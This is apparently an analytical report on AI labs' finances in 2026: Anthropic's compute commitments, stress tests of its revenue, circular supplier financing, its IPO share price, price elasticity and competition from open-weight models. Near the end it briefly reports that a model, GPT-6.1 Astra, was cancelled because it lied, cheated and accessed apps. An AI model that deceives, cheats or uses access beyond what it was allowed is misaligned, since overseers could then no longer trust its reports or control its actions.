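At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that a lab that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it sees only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. Its need for $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter is consistent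 with this approach, since a cautious buyer will run short when demand is strong. How well the approach protects Anthropic from overcommitting depends on how accurately it estimates a bad outcome.

If demand falls short, a lab can lose money because some of its costs don't fall with revenue. A lab with $172 million of revenue, $100 million of compute costs and other costs that stay at a third of revenue would make about $15 million. If revenue dropped by a quarter, to $129 million, and the compute contract were fixed, the lab would lose $14 million. If it could also cut compute costs by a quarter, it would still make $11 million.

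Anthropic's customers mostly have flexibility that Anthropic lacks. In its S-1, as quoted by Kahn, the company wrote that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate cash for its commitments.

### What the two labs have promised

OpenAI has about $750 billion in compute commitments through the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030, so OpenAI has promised much more than Anthropic for the next few years, with lower sales to pay for it.

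| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments | $895.4 billion, to 2045 | about $750 billion |
| Part that falls before 2031 | $447.5 billion | about $750 billion |
| Funds at the end of September 2026 | $146.6 billion, including unused credit | over $130 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue, annualised | $67.8 billion | $40 billion |
| Commitments before 2031 ÷ annualised revenue | 6.6 | about 19 |

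Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September. Its $146.6 billion of liquidity (cash, short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit) would cover that about twice, but only a third of the spending before 2031. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, including $451.6 billion before 2031. That changes the calculations below by about 1%.

These totals grow quickly. In early September, Parekh cited $517 billion in commitments for Anthropic. That same week, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found only a little over $180 billion in the company's own announcements, which therefore left out most of the total Parekh cited.

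Some of the contracts are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Of that, $121.3 billion is for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic can end these contracts only in limited cases, such as a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix. By contrast, $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights, according to *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026). For example, a lease may lapse if the landlord can't get permits or financing.

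Nobody outside OpenAI can divide its contracts the same way. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) traced $730.4 billion of these contracts through suppliers' filings and company announcements, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. For $688 billion of that total, the documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel.

### A stress test for Anthropic

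The $447.5 billion averages about $105 billion a year over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 through 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $181 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter pace.

Revenue doesn't have to reach that level at once. If it grows at an annual rate *a* from the third quarter's $16.96 billion, total revenue over the next 17 quarters is

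16.96 × [(1 + *a*)^(1/4) + (1 + *a*)^(2/4) + … + (1 + *a*)^(17/4)] billion dollars

Growth of about 47% a year gives the required total of $770 billion. Anthropic grew by that much in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic could also break even with less revenue. Excluding the donation charge, its operating costs other than compute were about a third of third-quarter revenue. If that share holds, Anthropic breaks even at $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute. The table shows the result at different growth rates, with growth starting either immediately or after a year of flat revenue.

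| Annual growth | Revenue per committed dollar | Profit or loss to the end of 2030 | Revenue per committed dollar, after a flat year | Profit or loss, after a flat year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.64 | −$255 billion | $0.64 | −$255 billion |
| 20% | $1.00 | −$151 billion | $0.84 | −$197 billion |
| 40% | $1.49 | −$2 billion | $1.08 | −$124 billion |
| 60% | $2.18 | $202 billion | $1.38 | −$35 billion |
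| 80% | $3.09 | $476 billion | $1.75 | $74 billion |

If revenue is flat for one year, it would have to grow about 79% a year in the others, rather than 47%, to keep the 1.72 ratio. Even so, slow growth would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. Its listing in November raised $81 billion, according to 박, which brings its funds to about $228 billion. That would cover the losses at 20% growth, with or without the flat year, but not the losses at zero growth. If Anthropic spent its reserves this way, however, it would enter 2031 with another $448 billion of commitments still to meet.

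Construction can fall behind schedule, just as demand can. Sean points out that labs pay only as suppliers deliver capacity, so delays reduce what they owe in the near term. If a fifth of the spending slipped past 2030, keeping the same ratio would take about $145 billion of annual revenue instead of $181 billion. A lab with strong demand would gain little from the delay, because it would have to turn customers away or rent capacity at short notice again.

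The even spread of $105 billion a year is a simplification, since payments are $69.8 billion in the first year and then average about $116 billion a year. The lower start gives revenue more time to grow, but it is still a large increase from the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute costs were running at less than $40 billion a year. Keeping the ratio would require $120 billion of revenue by September 2027, or growth of roughly 24% a quarter.

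Anthropic could also reduce its computing bill by reselling capacity or renegotiating. Suppliers have a reason to bargain with a customer this large, but both options would work worst in a general fall in demand, when Anthropic would need them most and other labs would have spare capacity too. Even if it escaped all $213.8 billion of conditional commitments, and all of them were due before 2031, it would still need about $95 billion of revenue a year. Its spending could also exceed the commitments, because a lab that grows fast will buy more compute than it has signed for, as Anthropic did all year. The test also treats payments as costs for the same period, although accounting rules for leases and prepayments may assign them to different periods.

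OpenAI's own projections imply much less revenue per dollar of compute. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on a July presentation. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, while annual revenue grew from about $36 billion to $350 billion. If revenue grew at a steady 77% a year, it would total about $760 billion over the period, or 89 cents for each dollar spent on compute and infrastructure.

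That plan needs outside money even if everything goes well. OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion in cash over the five years. Forlini cites a newer report that OpenAI will use $45 billion in 2026, which leaves about $233 billion for the next four years. With roughly $130 billion in hand, it has to raise at least $100 billion more from investors or lenders. It is reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after reducing both the amount and its target valuation.

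### How analysts project revenue

The simplest way to project revenue is to extend recent growth, but this soon gives absurd results. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter until the end of 2030, its revenue would reach about $47 trillion a year, well above US GDP.

Most forecasts therefore assume that growth slows, and the result depends on how fast. If Anthropic's quarterly growth rate shrinks by a fifth each quarter (47%, then 38%, then 30%), revenue levels off at about $360 billion a year. The company then earns $2.53 in revenue for each dollar committed to computing and is very profitable. If the rate shrinks by two-fifths each quarter (47%, 28%, 17%), revenue levels off at $130 billion a year, and the company earns $1.17 per committed dollar, which isn't enough to cover its costs.

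We have only a few quarters of data for choosing between the two cases. Growth fell by about two-thirds between the second and third quarters, faster than in either case. But Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. If sales stayed at October's pace, fourth-quarter growth would be about 19%. If the run rate rose by another $10 billion each month in November and December, growth would be about 34%, which is between the two cases.

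A third method starts from the work that AI might do. Imagine 100 million office workers who earn $60,000 a year on average. If AI can take over 10% of their work, and employers pay a quarter of the value of that work to AI companies, the market is worth

100 million × $60,000 × 10% × 25% = $150 billion a year

That is less than Anthropic alone needs in the stress test. If the share of work rises to 30%, the market is $450 billion, enough for several labs. This method is useful for checking whether a forecast is possible, because it estimates the most that customers could sensibly pay, but it doesn't predict when they will pay it. The last share is the hardest to estimate, since competition may leave most of the value with the employer.

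### How past forecasts have turned out

OpenAI's revenue projection of about $36 billion for 2026 looks nearly right. Revenue was about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a fourth quarter at November's run rate would bring the year to $34.9 billion. Its later targets were less accurate. November's run rate fell about 20% short, which implies an annualized target of around $62 billion. Executives had presumably raised their expectations after the strong third quarter.

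OpenAI's spending forecasts have changed at least as much. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The figure in the July presentation was $856 billion, 43% higher, though Stan warns that it may cover more kinds of infrastructure. Over roughly the same period, projected cash use fell from $305 billion to $278 billion because partners would finance much of the construction.

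Outsiders had a mixed record too. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 6 September, traders on the betting market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of October at 88.5%. Trading did not begin until 19 November. The traders also saw about a 60% chance that the company would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day. It probably fell short, since its value only came close to that at the highest price of the first few days. Neither bet was about sales, so they are better evidence of traders' enthusiasm than of their skill at forecasting revenue.

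| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's second-quarter revenue: at least $10.9 billion (company) | May 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's 2026 revenue: $35–44 billion (PitchBook) | June 2026 | $33.2 billion by the end of September |
| OpenAI's 2026 revenue: about $36 billion (company) | July 2026 | on course for about $35 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of November: about $62 billion (company) | autumn 2026 | about $50 billion |
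| Anthropic listed by 31 October: 88.5% (Polymarket) | September 2026 | listed on 19 November |

The labs' forecasts were good for periods already under way but poor when sales changed direction. None extended more than a year ahead, whereas the commitments depend on sales in 2029 and 2030. Over that time, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in sales. A company that grows 50% a year instead of 40% ends up a third larger after four and a quarter years.

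### When suppliers are also investors

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and other technology companies agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic when it listed, according to the Milwaukee Sun. EconoTimes describes this as a placement separate from the public offering. Most of the named companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity or the chips used to provide it, and Amazon and Google already held stakes worth more than $100 billion.

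Critics call such arrangements circular finance. For example, a chip company might invest $10 billion in a lab, which then spends the money on the company's chips. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares in a fast-growing customer, though no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors may then value the chip company as if the demand were independent, and it can use its higher share price to finance more deals.

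Anthropic's ties to its suppliers go beyond shares. Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose a customer and also have to cover the debt it guaranteed.

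Nvidia has similar links with OpenAI but has reduced them. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that a letter of intent for $100 billion became a $30 billion stake. In August, Nvidia also cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026).

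One defence of these deals is that suppliers have long financed customers who buy expensive equipment. These suppliers also know the product and the demand for it better than most lenders would, and they lose their own money if they are wrong. Nvidia's retreat suggests that they limit their exposure.

Anthropic's accounts support a stronger defence. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion. Customers therefore paid for all the compute it used, and its operations brought in cash before any new investment. Some investors are also customers, such as Microsoft, which buys Claude for its engineers, but no customer provided more than 10% of revenue. The $26 billion would pay for about four and a half months of the coming year's commitments, so it helps pay future bills but does little to explain past sales.

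The defence is much weaker for OpenAI, whose costs are about twice its revenue. It needs investors' money to pay its suppliers now, and some of those investors are also its suppliers. This circular finance means a loss of confidence could spread quickly, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's customers aren't real. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of AI compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks, so suppliers would struggle to replace either.

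### What Anthropic's share price shows

Anthropic sold 825 million shares at $83 each, above its expected range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion. That was less than the $2 trillion some had talked about when it filed (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*).

The shares then reached $115 before falling as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closing that day at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). One analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The shares had recovered to a record close by 3 December (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*), and the next day they were about 45% above the $83 offer price, at roughly $120.

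Anthropic's share price rose by nearly half in ten days, and no known change in its customers was large enough to explain the rise. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the earlier fall either. The public offering covered only about 5% of the company, so fairly little buying or selling can move the price. More shares will reach the market when insiders can sell. In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) sees this as a test of whether the higher price will last.

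Many investors treat Anthropic as a bet on AI as a whole, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). Large technology shares had already fallen sharply in late October over the cost of AI, and investors worried that higher interest rates would make data centres too expensive to finance. Such fears can lower Anthropic's share price even if it keeps all its customers.

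On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell 12% after the report of OpenAI's flat sales and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. Investors may have concluded that OpenAI's weakness was a problem for its suppliers but not for its main rival, though one day's trading is weak evidence for this.

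A share price can be used to estimate roughly how much growth investors expect. At $120 a share, Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion. If investors eventually pay 25 times annual profit for its shares, and it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need $320 billion of annual revenue to justify that value. In the stress test, a company growing at 47% a year reaches annualized revenue of about $350 billion by the end of 2030. Today's buyers are therefore counting on roughly the growth that the compute contracts require, but their expectation is not independent evidence that it will happen.

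Anthropic's share price also affects whether it can meet its computing commitments. At a valuation of $2 trillion, it could raise $20 billion by issuing 1% more shares, enough to cover more than three months of the coming year's commitments. At half that valuation, it would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount. A high share price can therefore help a lab meet its commitments when sales are weak, but weak sales would probably also lower the share price.

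## Reading what commercial success does to competition

The market for AI models can grow quickly while every seller remains easy to overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported about $10 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and $27 billion in the third. Between the first and second quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose, but its share of the combined total fell from 55% to 37% because nearly nine-tenths of the increase went to Anthropic.

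New customers' spending had shifted to Anthropic earlier. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used Ramp's data on companies buying AI tools for the first time. In early December 2025, these companies split their spending 60/40 between OpenAI and Anthropic. The split was even by early January, and Anthropic was getting more than 73% by mid-March.

In the third quarter, OpenAI's new models and price cuts stopped its loss of share to Anthropic, and the two labs' sales grew at about the same rate. But OpenAI's share of their combined revenue stayed at 37%, so it had not won back what it lost. These shares are rough because the labs count revenue differently, though a constant difference in method can't explain an 18-point fall in one quarter.

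Over a longer period, the market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from just over two equal sellers to nearly five.

The markets for individual uses of AI models are more concentrated than the market as a whole. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. On OpenRouter in 2025, the concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming and close to 8,000 for translation. The leading lab still changed often, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point that year.

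### Using several labs and moving between them

Most of Anthropic's business customers in Ramp's data also pay OpenAI, but a company that pays two labs may use one of them for nearly all its work. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, so the team thinks they were mainly experimenting. OpenAI made nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time, so many of these firms were probably choosing between two OpenAI models.

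Sacra describes companies switching more actively in 2026, moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model is best at a task. Even a small account with a second supplier makes switching easier, because the customer has already agreed on terms and checked that supplier's security.

A lab can also lose share without losing customers. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it quickly gained a large part of OpenRouter's traffic, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate fall in the use of other models. This is possible because total usage is growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from about 12 billion tokens in early 2024 to about 164 trillion in the autumn of 2026.

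On OpenRouter, a developer can change models by editing one line, but a company whose own customers depend on the answers has more work to do before switching. According to an Anthropic case study, the contract-review company Spellbook chooses models by using Claude Fable to draft criteria, having legal specialists check them, and looking for the models that come closest to Fable's behaviour. In one test, it has a model review the same contract ten times and scores how consistently the model flags the same issues.

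Suppose a customer spends $50,000 a month on one lab's model, and a rival's model would cost 20% less. If testing the new model and adapting the customer's software to it costs $60,000, the customer needs six months to recover that cost. By then the first lab may have released a better or cheaper model. When the leading model changes often, customers have more reasons to switch but less time to benefit from each switch.

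Switching labs is harder when a customer has built its daily work around one lab's product. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur list what accumulates in the product, including stored conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and whole business processes. Employees also become skilled at using that lab's agents. None of this is part of the model, and the customer may be unable to take it to another lab.

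Contracts can also keep customers or drive them away. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Anthropic has sometimes backed down. It planned to stop some agent and third-party software from drawing on ordinary subscription limits, but paused the change just before it was due to start in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026).

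### When a price cut pays for itself

A price cut reduces what a lab earns on each token but encourages customers to use more of them. The price elasticity of demand measures the second effect. It is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity is *e* and a lab cuts its price by a fraction *d*, its revenue is multiplied by

(1 − *d*)^(1 − *e*)

The cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

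Elasticity depends heavily on what competitors do. Suppose a lab sells 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, spends $2 per million to serve them, and then cuts its price to $8. If other labs keep their prices, some of their customers switch, and the lab's volume rises by 40%. If the others match the cut, customers have no new reason to switch, and volume rises by only 10%, from tasks that were too expensive before.

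| | Tokens | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 billion | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Rivals keep their prices | 140 billion | $1,120,000 | $280,000 | $840,000 |
| Rivals match the cut | 110 billion | $880,000 | $220,000 | $660,000 |

The elasticity is about 1.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit. If serving cost $4 per million tokens, the first price cut would raise revenue by 12% but lower the lab's profit after serving costs from $600,000 to $560,000.

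Anthropic's list prices fell by different amounts for different models in 2026. The earlier Sonnet and Opus prices below come from a June list in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), and the later ones come from Sacra.

| Model line | Earlier price per million tokens, input / output | Autumn 2026 | Cut | Extra use needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 | 33% | 50% |
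| Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% | 25% |
| Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | none | none |

Anthropic estimates in its amended filing, quoted by Nolan, that "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4%.

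The $600 million leaves out any usage that the lower prices attracted, so the cuts may not have lost Anthropic money. The extra usage would have earned back about half of that amount with an elasticity of 0.5 and all of it with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 2, the cuts would have left Anthropic nearly $600 million better off. The company might also have lost customers if it had kept its old prices while OpenAI was cutting, and the filing can't show how many.

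Demirer and colleagues offer the most careful estimate of the price elasticity of demand. They studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that other companies can host them. They compared hosts of the same model from day to day as prices changed, so differences between models couldn't distort the result. They found an elasticity of 1.11, which means a host that cut its price by 10% could expect about 12% more use and 1% more revenue.

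Much of that extra use presumably comes from other hosts, so elasticity for the whole market must be lower. The team doubts that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. They could raise it over several years, since companies need time to find new uses. The estimate doesn't measure the choices of Anthropic's large customers, because it applies only to open-weight models and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

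Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker effect: a 10% lower price came with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they compared different models, and expensive models are usually better, which hides part of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate also drops, to 0.55, when they ignore differences between models.

OpenAI's autumn figures on Ramp look more like the case where lower prices reduce revenue. Token use rose by about 27%, but spending fell by about 14%. The average price had fallen by about a third, so use would have had to rise by almost half to keep spending level. A few large accounts or a move to cheaper models could explain some of this, so the figures aren't a clean measure of elasticity.

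A lab can limit the damage by cutting only the prices that matter most to customers who might leave. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic has since cut the price of rereading stored text on Fable by 75%, which mostly helps agents that repeatedly read the same files. Forkast, a news site, reports savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agents' tasks. It also reports that Cognition, which makes coding agents, has been moving work from Opus 5 to Fable. Such a cut can raise revenue if enough customers move up from a cheaper model.

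### Pressure from open-weight models

In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. But their share of OpenRouter's traffic rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter to customers, who may also worry about privacy or want better support.

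Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set prices without winning much of the market. Suppose a closed model costs $1,000 for a job and an open one costs $100. The customer should pay the extra $900 only if the closed model saves at least that much in employees' time or avoided mistakes. As open models improve, that saving shrinks, and the lab selling the closed model has to lower its price even if the customer never leaves.

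This pressure is weaker for the best models. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which customers with simple needs leave for open models, those with the most valuable work stay, and the closed lab does best by cutting prices for the customers in between. Anthropic's prices roughly follow this pattern. It cut Sonnet's prices the most, cut Opus's less, and left Fable's basic prices unchanged. Du also found that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.6 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices show no clear trend.

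The practical objections to open models are also getting weaker. Sacra reports that American companies such as Fireworks now run Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, entirely within the United States and without keeping customers' data. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which can run on two desktop computers, according to Patience. Meta earns nothing directly from the model, so the usual limits on how long a company can sell below cost hardly apply.

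### When partners and customers are also competitors

Google sells Claude and its own Gemini models through the same cloud service. A company that buys Claude there can try Gemini without finding a new supplier, which makes it easier to leave Anthropic. But Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same wherever they are sold, so competition between clouds does little to reduce Claude's price. Google also earns money from Claude as a reseller, a supplier of compute and a shareholder, so it has less reason than an ordinary rival to push customers away from Claude.

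Bundling is a more direct threat. Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini. Narayanan and Kapur point out that the AI then seems to cost nothing extra, and that the seller can add it to a contract the customer was going to renew anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable office software to bundle.

The labs compete with their own customers too. Cursor was one of Anthropic's largest customers when Anthropic began selling Claude Code to the programmers Cursor served. Cursor has since built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives it more control over its costs and makes it less dependent on a competitor.

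Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, but OpenAI was also moving into law. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (September 2026) announces a version of its best model for law firms and for companies such as Harvey and Legora that sell them software. A software company can bargain with one lab by threatening to move to the other, but neither lab has promised not to compete with it. Large buyers can also invest in their own tools. Evans reports that the law firm Kirkland & Ellis plans to spend $500 million on its own legal AI tools.

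A lab that competes with its customers risks reliable token sales for a chance at the larger sums that users pay for finished products. Narayanan and Kapur cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that the labs will let their API businesses decline in order to protect more profitable products. Anthropic's published figures don't separate API sales from sales of its own agents, so they can't show whether such a decline has begun.

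### Who keeps the profit

Evans compares AI models with several older industries. He mostly dismisses the comparison with the fibre-optic bubble of the late 1990s, because companies laid cable far ahead of demand during that bubble, whereas demand for AI exceeds supply. He finds the other comparisons more useful, though he doesn't think anyone can use them to predict what will happen.

| Industry | How it compares with AI models | Who kept the profit |
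|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | Use soars, and the units of sale say little about value to the customer | Mostly the companies whose services run over the networks |
| Cloud computing | Suppliers differ somewhat, but customers don't choose an application by its cloud | Clouds earn money on infrastructure and little on the applications |
| Operating systems | Each new user makes the product more valuable to others, which isn't yet true of AI models | The owners of Windows and iOS |
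| Chip-making | Staying at the frontier costs more each time | TSMC, the last company at the frontier, but its customers earn far more |

Evans thinks chip-making is the most favourable plausible comparison for the labs today. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and the number of leading manufacturers has fallen from dozens to one. TSMC made $56 billion in profit last year, but Apple, which depends on its chips, made more than twice that. Even a lab that outlasted every competitor might therefore keep only a small part of the value of AI.

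Narayanan and Kapur agree that selling model output is a poor long-term business, and attribute this to Bertrand competition. If several companies make the same product at the same cost, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls until it only just covers the cost of making one more unit. They calculate that at a 5% profit margin, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year.

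Prices are far from that point, since Anthropic's tokens sell for several times what they cost to produce. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the high margins to a temporary capacity shortage and expect them to fall. But the market for open-weight models gives some reason to doubt that they will fall all the way. Hosts of an identical model charge very different prices, and the elasticity between them is only 1.11. Bertrand's theory implies a much higher elasticity, because a small price cut should win nearly every customer. Customers apparently care enough about speed and reliability that even these sellers are not interchangeable.

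Narayanan and Kapur differ from Evans mainly in what they expect the labs to do next. They think the labs can escape competition by selling products that are hard to replace, as cloud companies did with specialised services, minimum-spending contracts and fees for moving data out. Claude Code is an early example. Evans is less sure that owning a model helps a lab win the market for products built on top of models, and the weaker sales of office agents so far support his caution.

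### Could the leaders become entrenched?

One argument that the leaders will stay ahead is scale. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number with open models reached 75. High training costs probably keep most newcomers away from the frontier, but rich companies can still reach it, as Meta did in October 2026 with a closed model called Muse Wonder. Patience doubts that Meta can sell the model widely without a cloud business or a sales force for large companies, so access to customers may protect the leaders better than training costs do.

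Data could also favour the largest labs. A search engine improves by using data on which results people click, and better results attract more people. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the economics consultancy Charles River Associates, found this kind of loop largely absent from generative AI. But it came out before coding agents spread widely, and records of which agents succeeded at real work could be more useful for training than ordinary chats. Most companies don't let labs train on such records, but Narayanan and Kapur warn that a lab may need to persuade only one customer in each industry, in return for a generous reward, to start the loop.

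AI-run research would be the most powerful advantage if it worked, because a lab with better models could do faster research and pull further ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats "closing the loop", or having AI develop better AI, as the core of its business plan in its S-1, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

However, faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. If research at both labs became twice as fast, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, because the follower could cover the same ground in half the time. METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, but the estimate doesn't include a comparison with OpenAI, and commercial leadership in 2026 gives little sign that one lab has sped up more than the other. Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead highly implausible, partly because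 the main labs have adopted each new method at nearly the same time.

### What competition authorities have found

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to shares or revenue and some consultation and control rights, and that the labs had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers, limit other developers' access to compute and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

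Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. In 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. Because the authority was deciding only whether merger law applied, it did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition. Anthropic has grown so much since then that a similar investment would almost certainly meet the size test today.

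The American concern about switching cloud providers has also become more relevant, since Anthropic now owes large minimum payments to three of them. Buying from all three makes it less dependent on any one. Narayanan and Kapur think the authorities have focused too narrowly on chips, data centres and models, and want them to examine finished products as well. A regulator can easily find minimum-spending clauses in a contract, but it is much harder to measure what a company would lose by giving up an agent that has spent years learning how its business works.

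## Judging the effect on how fast new capabilities are released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, about three weeks later. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this as "breakneck speed". OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it over safety concerns. Competing for customers gives a lab a reason to release models quickly. However, a fast schedule may only mean that research is going well, and commercial success can also slow a lab down.

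### How sales can change the pace

Sales pay for the compute that trains the next model, and fast-growing sales persuade investors to pay for more. If this effect is large, a lab with disappointing sales should train fewer or smaller models some months later. That has not yet happened at OpenAI. Its revenue grew by less than 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but investors covered the gap between revenue and spending, so spending kept rising and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The coming year will be a better test, since OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn and it is reportedly struggling to complete a funding round.

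A rival's launch can shorten the time a lab spends on testing. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, which gives a rough idea of the pressure. At that rate, a lab that launches seven weeks late loses 9% to 17% of its lead. The best evidence would be internal schedules showing that a lab brought a launch forward or dropped a safety test after a competitor's announcement, but outsiders usually see only the launch date.

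Labs also direct more research to products that sell well, as OpenAI's shift towards Codex in 2026 suggests. Budgets and staff numbers for each project would show how common such shifts are. Skills that customers pay for should improve faster than others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that Claude made its largest gains this year in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. Coding earns Anthropic a lot of money, but mathematics presumably earns it very little, so sales can't be the whole explanation. Computers can check code and many mathematical answers, which makes both easier to train for.

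Finally, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that if data centres open late, Anthropic would similarly have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere.

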